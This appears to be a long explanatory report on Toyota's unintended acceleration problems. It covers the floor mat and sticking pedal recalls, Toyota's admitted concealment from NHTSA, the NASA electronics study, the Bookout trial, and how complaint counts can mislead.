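According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota admitted in its 2014 criminal settlement, the company was studying its own cars that summer and fall. It found that several models, including most of those NHTSA suspected, had features that made the pedal more likely to get trapped, such as no clearance between a fully pressed pedal and the floor. Toyota did not tell NHTSA about these findings. An internal email celebrated the deal, noting that a pedal recall could have meant "upwards of $100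 million + in unnecessary costs".

NHTSA could have asked Toyota for more information. In April it had asked for any tests related to the ES350's mats, but it sent no new request when it upgraded the case in August. It closed the case without any of Toyota's own data on problems with the Camry, although the fatal crash had involved a Camry.

Soon after the recall, Toyota's engineers set a minimum clearance of 10 millimeters between the pedal and the floor, and required tests with loose mats. The company applied these rules only when it completely redesigned a model, which happened every three to five years. *Update Report* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2010) adds that in 2007 Toyota had also begun studying other carmakers' brake override systems, which cut engine power when the driver presses the brake. Toyota kept selling the ES350 without the extra clearance or an override.

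### The San Diego crash

On August 24, 2009, Frank Bernard of San Diego County borrowed a 2009 ES350 from a Lexus dealer in El Cajon while the dealer serviced his own car. Merging onto a freeway, he accelerated briskly to get ahead of a truck and then lifted his foot, but the car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 miles per hour. He pressed the engine button a few times without effect. He braked hard and steadily until the car slowed to about 25 or 30 miles per hour, then pulled onto the shoulder and shifted into neutral. He looked down and saw the accelerator stuck under the floor mat.

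Bernard returned the car the next evening. He told sheriff's investigators that he had explained the problem to the receptionist, said he thought the mat had caused it, and told her, "you need to tell someone". She suggested that he tell the employee who brought him his own car, but he assumed she would pass it on.

She first told investigators she had never received a complaint about a loaner. In a second interview, she remembered an older couple, and a man who said the mat had made the car go full throttle. She said she had told the employee who cleaned the cars, but he had told investigators he had never heard of a complaint about this car. The sheriff's report, which is in NHTSA's files, does not establish who was right. The cleaner remembered vacuuming the mats on August 27 without taking them out.

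Two more customers drove the car without trouble, one of them at up to 65 miles per hour. On August 28 the dealer lent it to Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer. He was driving with his wife, their 13-year-old daughter and his brother-in-law that evening when the accelerator stuck. One witness saw the Lexus on the freeway shoulder at about 25 miles per hour, with hazard lights flashing and dark smoke near the front. Within about a minute it passed her at 80 or 90. Saylor had apparently almost stopped the car before the brakes overheated. His brother-in-law called 911 and said that the accelerator was stuck and they had no brakes. The car reached the end of the freeway at more than 100 miles per hour, hit another vehicle and went down an embankment, killing all four people in the Lexus.

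Investigators found the pedal melted to a rubber mat made for a larger Lexus, the RX400h. The dealer's vice president told them that such a mat would not fit an ES350. When they put one in another ES350, it fit, lined up with the hooks, and trapped the pedal every time they pressed it.

The sheriff's department and NHTSA both concluded that the mat had trapped the pedal, although the evidence was incomplete. Toyota's technicians could not read the event data recorder, and the wreck was too badly damaged for investigators to rule out other faults. Investigators also did not know whether the mat had been pushed forward before the crash or by it. The Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat's role in fatal Toyota crash* emphasized these gaps. But Bernard's account strongly supports the conclusion, since he had seen the mat trap the pedal in the same car three days earlier.

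The dealer could have prevented the crash by looking at the mat. Bernard's complaint named the cause, as some GM owners' complaints had, but the dealer had no reliable way to get it to someone who would act on it.

### The recalls of October 2009 and January 2010

After the crash, NHTSA decided that replacing mats and warning people to fasten them would not solve the problem, so it turned to the pedal. Its inspectors noted that the lever in Saylor's car was not hinged and could not give way if something obstructed it, according to Automotive Fleet's *Report Sheds New Light on Fatal Lexus Crash*. NHTSA testers had described the same rigid pedal two years earlier.

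Toyota again resisted a recall. Its recall managers in Japan wanted to avoid declaring a vehicle defect and to keep the number of models small. On September 25 NHTSA named eight models and said it would open an investigation if Toyota refused to recall them. Toyota agreed three days later, and on October 5 it filed the recall of 3.8 million vehicles. Dealers would shorten or replace the pedals. At NHTSA's urging, Toyota also added a brake override to the cars with push-button ignition, but not to those with ordinary keys.

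NHTSA had chosen the eight models mainly from owners' complaints. Toyota's internal tests that fall showed the complaints were a good guide, but the company did not share the measurements. Seven of the eight models had 10 millimeters of clearance or less, and a mat designed for the car trapped the pedal in seven of them. The complaints had missed the Corolla, however, one of Toyota's best-selling cars, which had no clearance. A Toyota engineer ranked it among the three worst.

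Toyota said publicly that a mat could interfere with the accelerator in any make of car. That was true, but in November one of its recall managers wrote that Toyota's cars were "inferior compared to other companies" at coping with badly fitted mats. Toyota also told owners that cars with compatible, secure mats had no defect. Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Pronounces and Toyota Pounces* points out that Toyota supported this claim by quoting NHTSA's finding that trapped pedals were the "only defect trend" in the cars it had examined.

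In January 2010 NHTSA told Toyota that it now had complaints about the Corolla and other models. Toyota immediately agreed to add the Corolla, the Highlander and the Venza to its recall, a total of 1.1 million vehicles. A manager explained privately that if Toyota inspected the cars and reported that they were like the Camry, NHTSA might ask why Toyota had not said so before.

### What Toyota hid about the sticking pedals

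Owners' complaints to NHTSA played almost no part in the discovery of the sticking pedals. By early 2011 the agency had identified only one complaint that it believed described the fault. An owner with a stiff pedal would probably take the car to a dealer, who would replace the part and send Toyota a warranty claim, so Toyota had most of the evidence. The first reports came from Europe in 2008 and early 2009, where customers called the problem "extremely dangerous". Toyota told European distributors how to repair affected cars and changed the pedals in new ones. It used the same pedals in the United States and described the fault in internal documents as a defect that mattered for safety, but it did not tell NHTSA.

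| Date | Inside Toyota | What NHTSA or the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | US staff report sticking pedals in a Camry and a Matrix | Nothing |
| September 2009 | An employee lists 39 warranty cases that may involve the fault; engineers reproduce it in a pedal from a US car | Nothing |
| October 2009 | Toyota orders a new pedal design for US cars, then cancels it | Toyota recalls eight models for trapped pedals |
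| November 2009 | A recall employee writes that Toyota can no longer treat mats as the only problem | Toyota gives NHTSA reports on three Corollas and some other cars, but does not explain the cause |
| December 2009 | Toyota orders the new pedals again | Toyota's website says it has addressed the "root cause" |
| January 2010 | Toyota receives more US reports, and a news outlet prepares a story about an Avalon | Toyota tells NHTSA about the fault and recalls 2.3 million vehicles |

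The October cancellation is the clearest evidence of concealment. Toyota had called the new design urgent and planned to scrap the old pedals. Sixteen days later, its engineers and recall managers canceled the order and told staff to notify the factories orally and put nothing in writing. Toyota admitted that it did this to keep NHTSA from learning about the fault. The cancellation meant that Toyota kept installing pedals it knew could stick.

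When Toyota ordered the change again in December, its engineers labeled it "minor" so that NHTSA would not notice. The part number therefore stayed the same, as it had for GM's improved ignition switch, and factories could use up the old pedals. Toyota also refused to let its US sales arm send dealers a bulletin about the fault, which the company would have had to share with NHTSA.

After telling NHTSA about the fault, Toyota gave the agency a history that left out the August and September reports. One employee who had attended the presentation then read the European complaints and reportedly said, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." Toyota told the public and Congress that it had learned of the US problem in October 2009 and fixed it within 90 days. It gave NHTSA the earlier dates in March 2010.

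### The fines and the 2014 settlement

In April 2010 Toyota agreed to pay $16.375 million for reporting the sticking pedals late. Later that year it agreed to pay the same amount over the trapped pedals and $16.05 million over an unrelated steering defect, according to the Department of Transportation's *Toyota Motor Corp will Pay $32.425 Million in Civil Penalties*. Each fine was the legal maximum. But $16.375 million was only about a sixth of what a pedal recall might have cost, according to the 2007 email, so the fines gave Toyota little financial reason to report a defect promptly. Toyota's fines from 2010 through 2012 totaled more than $66 million, according to Tucker (2014) in *US files charge against Toyota, $1.2B penalty*.

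Toyota paid a much larger sum, $1.2 billion, in the criminal settlement of March 2014. It also accepted an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred a single wire fraud charge for three years, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The charge concerned misleading statements to customers in 2009 and 2010. The penalty was less than 1 percent of the company's automotive revenue for the year ending in March 2010. GM paid $900 million the following year for a defect linked to many more deaths, so the size of these penalties is a poor measure of the harm.

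The judge who accepted the deal called the case a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct" and urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible (Associated Press, 2014). Toyota said it had made fundamental changes and now responded to customers' concerns more quickly.

### Whether the 2004 exclusion delayed the discovery

In 2004, ODI excluded long events of the kind that drivers with trapped pedals later described. If investigators had followed up those complaints then, they might have checked the floor mats. A trapped pedal was a plausible cause, since Toyota recalled other vehicles in 2005 and 2006 because nearby parts could trap the accelerator. Some of the long events that Toyota left out of its submission may also have involved mats.

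There is better evidence that the exclusion made little difference. Most of the complaints ODI excluded as long events seem to have been parking lot crashes. The inquiry covered 2002 and 2003 models, and according to Kane and colleagues, the oldest cars in the October 2009 recall were 2004 models. The redesigned ES350 went on sale a few years after the inquiry closed. The rule also did not stop ODI from taking up the Lexus complaints quickly in 2007, even though some of the drivers said they could not stop the car with the brakes.

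The two-year delay between the mat recall and the pedal recall is much better documented. NHTSA already knew that a mat could hold the accelerator down, and the Tacoma complaints and Jeffrey Pepski's petition showed that the danger extended beyond the 55,000 mats Toyota had replaced.

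## Whether the other Toyota complaints were driver error or faulty electronics

Trapped and sticking pedals accounted for a minority of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Many of the other owners blamed the electronic throttle, and some witnesses at congressional hearings in early 2010 agreed with them. One witness, David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing faults into their circuits. That March, NHTSA asked NASA to look for a defect in the throttle's electronics. NHTSA's own staff reread ten years of complaints and inspected cars that had recently crashed. The two agencies published their findings in February 2011.

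### Ten years of complaints

Between January 1, 2000, and March 5, 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints of every kind. To find those about unintended acceleration, staff searched the owners' accounts for words such as "surge", "lunge" and "takes off", according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The search produced 19,269 matches. Staff read them all and kept 11,454. Of those, 9,701 concerned vehicles from model years 1998 to 2010, including 3,054 about Toyotas.

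About 40 percent of the keyword matches were about something else, such as hesitation or antilock brakes. As a check, staff searched again by component code and found 146 Camry complaints that the keywords had missed. These described much the same mix of incidents, so the keyword search had probably not skewed the results.

NHTSA then sorted the complaints by how fast the car was going when the trouble began. It left out 810 of the Toyota complaints because they were too vague or described several incidents.

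| Speed at the start | All makes, share of complaints | All makes, share of crashes | Toyota, share of complaints | Toyota, share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| Under 15 mph | 33% | 51% | 47% | 65% |
| 15 to 45 mph | 12% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Over 45 mph | 19% | 7% | 19% | 6% |

Half of the Toyota complaints in the two slowest groups, and 70 percent of the crashes, involved a driver pulling into or out of a parking space. Toyota's figures are close to those for the whole industry, so most of these drivers probably had the same kind of accident as drivers of other makes. But Toyotas accounted for almost a third of the complaints, a share that publicity had helped raise.

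Camrys from the 1998 to 2001 model years had cable throttles, so an electronic throttle cannot have caused their crashes. In 48 percent of the complaints about them, the car took off at low speed as the driver was braking or about to brake, and such incidents made up 75 percent of the crashes. For the 2002 to 2006 models, the first with electronic throttles, the figures were 69 and 85 percent, and owners described very similar crashes. The complaints about the 2007 to 2010 models were different in that 23 percent involved a car that kept going after the driver let up on the accelerator at road speed, as it would with a trapped pedal.

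### When "the brakes did nothing" can be true

A driver who says her car surged into a wall in a parking lot while she was pressing the brake is describing a simultaneous failure of the throttle and the brakes, which investigators of the Audi 5000 had found implausible. NHTSA found no such brake failure in its complaints, inspections or warranty records, and NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes.

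NHTSA's tests of 20 Camrys confirmed its earlier finding from one owner's car that modest force on the brake pedal, at most 44 pounds, held the car still at full throttle. With the throttle wide open at 65 miles per hour, one steady push of 112 pounds or less, the maximum in a standard federal brake test, stopped or nearly stopped the cars. So even if a computer had opened the throttle, a driver with her foot on the brake should have felt the engine strain while the car stayed more or less where it was. A driver who remembers pressing a pedal hard is probably telling the truth, but if the car sped up as she pressed, the pedal was almost certainly the accelerator.

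The same complaint can be true on a highway, because the driver has time to overheat the brakes or use up their vacuum assistance. Without that assistance, the force needed to hold even a stationary Camry at full throttle rose to between 87 and 268 pounds, and few people could manage the upper end. NHTSA found heat damage from long braking only in cars whose trouble had begun at highway speed.

NHTSA's reasoning was less convincing for a smaller group of complaints, in which a car sped up as the driver braked for a traffic light or slowing traffic. The agency attributed most of these to drivers pressing the wrong pedal too, since pressing the brake cannot open the throttle. That is good reason to doubt that braking caused the surge, but something else could have caused it at the same time. The first press of the brake should still have worked, but a driver who pumped the pedal at 40 miles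 per hour might honestly report that the brake had not worked.

### What the recorders showed

The argument about brakes relies on an inference about how drivers used the pedals. Between March and August 2010, NHTSA tested that inference more directly by inspecting 58 crashed Toyotas, chosen mainly because it expected that it could read their event data recorders. NHTSA learned of about half of the crashes from owner complaints and the rest from police, insurers, news reports and Toyota.

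Six of the cars yielded no usable data. Twelve of the crashes turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. In one, a driver parallel parking pressed the accelerator harder and harder while a wheel was stuck against the curb. In five others, the car drifted out of its lane or off the road with little or no acceleration. Of the remaining 40 crashes, NHTSA attributed one to a floor mat and 39 to pedal misapplication.

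In 29 of those 39 crashes, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or so. In 35, the accelerator reading held steady or increased. Most of the crashes began at 15 miles per hour or less, nearly all in driveways and parking lots. Twenty-four of the 39 drivers were 65 or older, which also fits human error better than an electronic fault, unless older people drove more of these cars.

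The floor mat crash is a good check on the recorders. The driver had been passing another vehicle on a highway, and the recorder showed the brake on throughout and the accelerator fixed at a high reading. The device could therefore detect a driver braking against an open throttle, but recorders did not show this pattern in most of the other crashes.

Critics did not trust the recorders. In *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011) described a 2007 RAV4 that hit a brick wall. Its recorder showed the brake off for five seconds, yet the car was slowing at a rate coasting could not explain. They thought the driver had probably been braking against an open throttle. The driver reported that both pedals were down, so the recorder may well have missed the braking. However, the driver could still have been pressing both pedals by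 mistake.

They also cited a fatal crash of a Toyota Tundra. The first readout showed that the impact had changed the truck's speed by 177 miles per hour. After Toyota corrected its software, the figure was 1.4 miles per hour, far too little to have wrecked the truck. NHTSA studied what was probably the same crash and concluded that only the data from after the impact were wrong. Its staff also compared the recorders with separate instruments on a test track, and the readings for speed, brake and accelerator agreed.

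A more serious limitation is that most Toyotas built before 2007 had recorders that stored no data from before a crash. The 2002 to 2006 Camrys, which had the highest rates of complaints, are therefore largely missing from this evidence. The recorder also takes its accelerator reading from the voltage of the pedal's sensors, so an electrical fault that produced the same voltage as a pressed pedal would be recorded as one. The brake reading comes from the brake light switch, so the absence of braking is stronger evidence than the accelerator reading.

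### NASA's search for an electronic cause

NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry, one of the models the recorders could not cover. Its engineers had Toyota's design drawings, more than 280,000 lines of source code and six Camrys NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained. They looked for a fault that could open the throttle more than 25 degrees beyond idle without leaving a trouble code in the car's computer. They judged that a smaller opening would not produce the crashes owners described.

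The throttle had several defenses against such a fault. If one of the pedal's two sensors failed, the computer went into a "limp home" mode that limited the throttle opening to about 15 degrees. If either sensor indicated that the driver had released the pedal, the computer cut fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute, however far the throttle was open. A fault could therefore make the car run away only if it produced the same signals as a pressed pedal or arose in the software that ran these checks.

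NASA thought two kinds of electronic failure could, in theory, cause unintended acceleration. In the first, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together produce the same signal as a driver pressing the pedal. The computer would detect the faults unless each had a resistance within a narrow range and they occurred in the right order. Gilbert had demonstrated a version of this. In the second, the main processor would malfunction and open the throttle while still running the fuel and ignition normally, and the processor that monitors it would not detect the malfunction.

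The engineers found half of the first scenario in a pedal NHTSA had obtained from a Camry that jerked when its owner pressed the accelerator. A tin whisker, a hairlike crystal that can grow from tin plating and conduct electricity, had connected the outputs of the pedal's two sensors. A second whisker was growing nearby but had not yet touched anything. NASA also found whiskers in similar places in pedals that had not failed.

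In a car with this short circuit, the pedal does nothing at first and then the car jumps forward. NHTSA measured throttle openings of up to 15 degrees. The jump ends when the driver releases the pedal, and the brakes work normally. The agency found only four complaints that seemed to match, none involving a crash. But Toyota's safeguards did not always catch the short. If it formed while the car was off and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the computer stored no trouble code. A driver who then pressed the pedal slowly could reach full throttle without the limp-home limit. NHTSA called Toyota's strategy for this fault "imperfect" but saw no evidence that it had put anyone in danger.

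NASA also exposed the six Camrys to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated. NASA found no path through the software that would open the throttle by itself, but warned that no practical amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints, although it added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system".

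Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further than NASA had when he announced the results. "The verdict is in," he said, in a release reposted by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

### The dispute over the warranty claims

NASA and NHTSA used warranty claims to judge whether the first scenario was happening on the road. They reasoned that for every pair of faults the computer missed, it should have caught many more faults, which would lead to trouble codes and repairs. Toyota's records covered 3.4 million Camrys with electronic throttles and contained only 404 claims with trouble codes for the pedal signals. NASA also counted complaints that seemed to involve both a large throttle opening and weak brakes. If electronics were to blame, NASA expected the pedal claims to outnumber these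 complaints, but in the first 36,000 miles of driving there were 249 claims and 305 complaints.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA’s Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), which the firm wrote for Safety Research & Strategies, criticized this comparison. Nobody knows what share of drivers complain to NHTSA, or what share of single faults end in a warranty repair, so comparing the two totals makes little sense. The method also meant, perversely, that each additional complaint of a runaway car weakened the case for an electronic cause. With 57 fewer complaints, the warranty claims would have been in the majority and NASA would have had some support for an electronic cause.

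Quality Control Systems Corp. also found complaints that the agencies had classified as weak or doubtful braking even though the drivers said the brakes had stopped the car. It could not check the warranty claims because NHTSA kept them secret. The claims came from Exponent, an engineering firm that Toyota's lawyers had hired to help defend it against a class action, and NHTSA did not mention this in its report. The agency also had not kept a full record of the complaints behind its own figures. According to Kane and colleagues, the pedal with the tin whisker would not have appeared among the warranty claims, because it came from a 2003 Camry and failed in 2009, after the warranty had expired.

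These objections are enough to discard NASA's comparison, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. Faults that the computer detects should still be far more common than pairs of faults that it misses, and some of the detected faults should occur while cars are under warranty. The Camrys had only about 14 of the relevant trouble codes per 100,000 cars, so hundreds of undetected pairs are unlikely. This reasoning applies only to the pedal sensors, however. A software fault might leave no trouble code, in which case warranty claims would not help find it.

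### What else the critics said NASA had missed

Kane and colleagues thought the study was too narrow. NASA had looked only for large throttle openings and overlooked smaller ones that could make a car lurch into a pedestrian. Nobody on its team specialized in engine control for cars, so it had relied on Toyota's engineers to explain the system. NHTSA officials who had overseen earlier Toyota inquiries were also directing this one. A Toyota employee had written in May 2009 that NHTSA was worried about requesting reports it could not explain, and that "they don't really want them".

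Some of their criticism was mistaken. They said NASA had never carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method of listing each way a part can fail and tracing the consequences. But the 2012 review from National Academies Press reproduces part of one that NASA did.

They had a better case on the Camry's complaint rate. Quality Control Systems Corp. calculated that owners of Camrys with electronic throttles complained of unintended acceleration at a higher rate than owners of older Camrys, even before the heavy news coverage. NHTSA noticed a similar difference in 2004 and asked Toyota to explain it. NASA replied, in effect, that complaints had not risen consistently across Toyota's models when the new throttle arrived. That counts against a flaw common to every version of the system, but not against one that affected only some cars.

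The higher rate could also have come from the pedals. The accelerator in the 2002 Camry responded more quickly than the old one, took about as much effort to press as the brake, and sat slightly closer to the center line of the steering wheel. Any of these changes might have made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal, or slower to notice that they had. NHTSA found the distance between the pedals normal and saw no reason to blame their design, but it planned further research. If the pedals were partly responsible, Toyota's new throttle system could have caused more crashes without any electronic failure.

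### The National Academies' review

NHTSA had also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for an independent review. Their committee reported in 2012 that the agency's reasoning about pedal misapplication was valid. The committee wrote that when a car takes off from a stop or a crawl and nobody can explain why the brakes failed, looking for causes other than pedal misapplication is unlikely to be useful. It also thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of the throttle.

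But the committee thought that even after staff concluded that a driver had pressed the wrong pedal, they should ask whether the car's design, or some odd behavior such as a surging engine, had contributed to the mistake. Investigators had asked this about the Audi 5000 in the 1980s.

The committee reviewed other people's tests, so its approval is a check on their reasoning and adds little new evidence about Toyota's electronics. It did draw attention to a weakness that NASA had described in an appendix. All the tasks in the Camry's software shared one large area of memory, and nothing prevented one task from accessing another's data. This made the software harder to check automatically, so NASA's analysts had to inspect much of it by hand.

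### *Bookout v. Toyota*

The Camry's memory was a central issue in an Oklahoma trial in October 2013. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry in September 2007 when she found she could not stop. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her lawyers said she had left the long skid marks on the road by pulling the parking brake.

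Their main technical witness was Michael Barr, a software engineer who had led a team that studied Toyota's source code for more than a year. He testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could shut down one of the main processor's tasks. That task calculated the throttle position and ran many of the safety checks, so its failure could leave the throttle open with no trouble code. Tests on a Camry had confirmed that the driver could lose control of the throttle when the task stopped. If the driver was already pressing the brake when this happened, a backup check might not act until she took her foot off it, which few people would do in a runaway car. Barr also said that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's memory could correct its own errors.

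Barr had described a specific way NASA's second scenario could happen, but he could not show that it had happened to Bookout. The fault would leave no trace, and the recorder in a 2005 Camry stored nothing from before a crash.

The jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared the company over another fatal Camry crash.

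Barr's testimony considerably weakens NASA's reassurance about the software. The verdict is weaker evidence, because a civil jury decides only what is more likely than not, and this one considered a single crash. That crash also began at road speed, where a driver who says the brakes failed may be right. The testimony explains the parking lot complaints much less well. If the task stopped, the simplest result would be that the throttle stayed where it was, which is nearly closed in a car creeping into a parking space. For the throttle to open wide, something else would also have to go wrong, and the brakes would still work.

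### The Tesla petition

NHTSA had a chance to apply its reasoning to Teslas, which have much better records because they log accelerator position and brake use. In 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor betting against Tesla's stock, petitioned the agency over sudden acceleration. He cited 127 complaints, which included 110 crashes and 52 injuries.

NHTSA denied the petition in January 2021. It wrote that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in every crash for which it had data, and that it had found no fault in the accelerators, motor controls or brakes that contributed to any of the incidents. Sparks had also submitted a theory that the cause was electronic, but the agency rejected it because the theory relied on mistaken assumptions about Tesla's design and logs.

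NHTSA's reasoning was essentially the same as in 2011, but with more data. It did not set complaints aside because the driver said the brakes had not worked, as it had in 2004. It also considered the question that the National Academies had raised, and said it had found no feature of the cars' design that made pedal errors more likely. The evidence still had one weakness from the Toyota inspections, because the accelerator readings in a Tesla's logs come from the pedal's own sensors. The brake data are therefore again the better evidence of what the driver's foot was doing.

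### Which explanation fits which complaint

| What the driver reported | Most likely cause | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car surged while parking, and the brakes did nothing | The driver pressed the accelerator | Brake tests, recorders, and similar crashes in cars with cable throttles | Whether the pedals' design made the mistake more likely |
| The car stayed at high speed after the driver let up on the accelerator | A floor mat trapped the pedal | Overheated brakes, and mats found in the cars | Whether software caused any of the cases with no loose mat |
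| The pedal did nothing, then the car jumped, often with a warning light on | A short circuit in the pedal sensor | The tin whisker that NASA found | How many owners never reported it or had it repaired |
| The car hesitated, shuddered or lurched again and again | The normal behavior of the engine or transmission | Toyota's own service bulletins | Whether a lurch startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal |
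| The car sped up on the road as the driver braked | Usually the wrong pedal | Recorders, though few covered the older Camrys | Whether a software fault like the one Barr described caused some of them |

If the electronic throttle did cause serious crashes, they are most likely among the road-speed complaints about the 2002 to 2006 Camrys, because those cars had the software that worried Barr and no useful data recorders. NHTSA had 544 complaints about those models. In about 6 percent, the driver was braking at road speed, and in another 3 percent, the driver had just released the accelerator. Of these roughly 50 complaints, some probably involved a driver pressing the wrong pedal or a loose floor mat.

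## What complaint counts can and cannot show

NHTSA, the carmakers and their critics often argued about whether a car had drawn enough complaints to suggest a defect. The number of complaints depended heavily on how many owners filed one and how staff sorted the reports.

### Splitting and excluding reports

Suppose 30 owners report the same defect, and an agency investigates any component code that reaches ten reports. Both numbers are illustrative, since NHTSA has no set number of reports that starts an investigation, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. The agency would investigate if all 30 reports were filed under one code, but not if they were split evenly among five, because each code would have only six. The real GM reports were filed under engine, electrical, steering and even headlight codes.

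A lower threshold would catch this defect, but codes also collect unrelated reports. If a code averages nine of those a year (again an illustrative number), chance will bring it to 15 or more about one year in 24, so six extra reports would not stand out. If the agency pools the five codes, the defect raises the total from an average of 45 to 75, which chance would almost never produce. *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry* used broad component groups for this reason. NHTSA's complaint data have 43 such groups and 751 detailed labels. But when owners file consistently, broad groups make a defect harder to spot. If all 30 reports had gone under one code, the jump from 9 to 39 would have stood out even more than the jump from 45 to 75.

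Excluding reports lowers the apparent complaint rate in proportion, however many cars are on the road. In the 2004 Toyota inquiry, ODI counted 20 relevant reports, while the Los Angeles Times found more than 400. Cutting 400 reports to 20 lowers the rate twentyfold. The newspaper's figure includes owner complaints and a sample of Toyota dealer reports, all about 2002 and 2003 Camrys and Lexus ES sedans. NHTSA knew of 260 of these cases, and Toyota had identified another 114. Even if the 84 complaints that ODI attributed to other systems are removed from the 400, the cut is about sixteenfold. Edgar Heiskell, a lawyer who was suing Toyota, said that excluding long events and those with ineffective brakes removed 80 percent of the cases, which would be a fivefold cut.

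How misleading this is depends on whether staff also cut the reports for the cars used for comparison. Suppose one car has 400 reports and a rival with equal sales has 200. If staff keep one report in 20 for both, 20 and 10 remain. The first car still has twice as many, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the evidence is much weaker. If they cut only the first car's reports, they compare 20 with 200, and the worse car looks ten times better than its rival.

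### When most of the reports are driver error

Setting aside 20 reports because each is 90 percent likely to be driver error would, on average, discard two that have some other cause. If the reports are independent, the chance that all 20 are driver error is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent.

Reports about the same model are rarely independent, though, and the answer depends heavily on how they are related. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and in each row a report has, on average, a 90 percent chance of describing a driver error.

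| What staff believe about the 20 reports | Chance that all 20 are driver error |
|---|---|
| Each is 90 percent likely to be driver error, independently | 12% |
| The model has a defect or doesn't, with even odds; if it does, each report is 80 percent likely to be driver error | 51% |
| All 20 have the same cause, which is 90 percent likely to be driver error | 90% |
| 18 parking lot reports are each 99 percent likely to be driver error, and two highway reports are each 9 percent likely, independently | Less than 1% |

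In the second row, if the model has no defect, all 20 reports are driver error. If it has a defect, there is only about a 1 percent chance that none of the reports involves it. The overall chance that all 20 are driver error is therefore slightly more than half.

NHTSA's case for driver error in nearly all the Toyota parking lot complaints relied on the same argument, that working brakes will hold a car against a wide-open throttle. If that argument had been wrong, NHTSA would have been wrong about hundreds of complaints at once. Investigators would have learned little about whether it was right from another hundred similar accounts, but they learned a lot by testing the brakes and reading the event data recorders.

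The last row is closer to the Toyota complaints as a whole. On average, the 20 reports still look like driver error, but two of them very probably have another cause. A screener who applied the average to all 20 would dismiss those two. It is better to estimate the chance of driver error separately for each kind of incident.

After its 2010 inspections, NHTSA attributed 39 of 40 crashes, or 97.5 percent, to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. At that rate, 20 independent reports would still have a 40 percent chance of including at least one crash with another cause. This is only a rough guide, because the inspected cars were not a random sample.

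### How publicity changes the count

The number of complaints equals the number of incidents times the chance that an owner reports one. NHTSA assumes that this chance stays constant unless something like news coverage changes it. Comparing the agency's survey of Lexus ES350 owners with its complaint file suggests that only about 1 percent of affected owners complained to it. If news coverage raised that share to 5 percent, for example, complaints would rise fivefold even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

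NHTSA received 71 percent of its complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas after the company announced the pedal recall in October 2009. It received 43 percent in February and March 2010 alone, around the time of the congressional hearings. Complaints alleging deaths rose even more steeply, from 11 in the almost ten years before the recall to 39 in the next five months, more than 80 times the earlier monthly rate. Half of the newly reported incidents were more than two years old, and some dated from 2001, so a sudden rise in fatal crashes could not explain them.

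In early 2010, owners were also reporting other incidents later than usual. Over the decade, they filed 64 percent of complaints within a month of the incident, compared with 42 percent in early 2010, when 26 percent of complaints concerned incidents more than a year old. The comparison is imperfect because the 64 percent covers complaints of every kind, while the 42 percent covers only unintended acceleration, which owners may always have been slower to report. NHTSA concluded that older incidents made up a major portion of the increase.

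Older incidents probably do not explain the whole rise in complaints. Suppose that complaints rose tenfold, an illustrative figure, and that the 64 percent had applied to unintended acceleration too. Of every 100 complaints before the publicity, 64 would have been about recent incidents. Afterward there would be 1,000 complaints, 420 of them about recent incidents, more than six times as many. Either more cars were accelerating on their own or more owners with recent incidents were reporting them, and we cannot tell which from the dates alone.

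Complaints about other companies' cars are better evidence that owners had become more likely to report problems. Complaints rose for every major manufacturer, and complaints about problems other than acceleration rose too. NHTSA received more than 38,000 complaints in 2009 and more than 65,000 in 2010. The Toyota recalls could have reminded owners of other cars that NHTSA takes complaints, but they could not have made those cars less reliable.

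Publicity from an investigation can itself increase complaints. Complaints jumped in March 2004 when NHTSA opened its inquiry into Toyota's electronic throttles, and some of the new complaints were about cars without electronic throttles. A rise in complaints after an investigation opens is therefore poor evidence that investigators are looking at the right cause.

A company that attributes complaints to publicity should be able to identify the news coverage. William Kronholm, the Tacoma owner, told the Los Angeles Times that he could find no evidence of the flood of coverage that Toyota had blamed. Staff can compare the dates of complaints and news stories, and give more weight to complaints filed before the first story appeared. Later complaints are still worth reading, because a driver may describe a trapped pedal well even after waiting two years.

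### Average cars and missing baselines

According to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says*, in 2007 NHTSA compared the Cobalt's air bag complaints with those of similar cars, and House investigators later criticized the agency for relying on this "generalized trend analysis."

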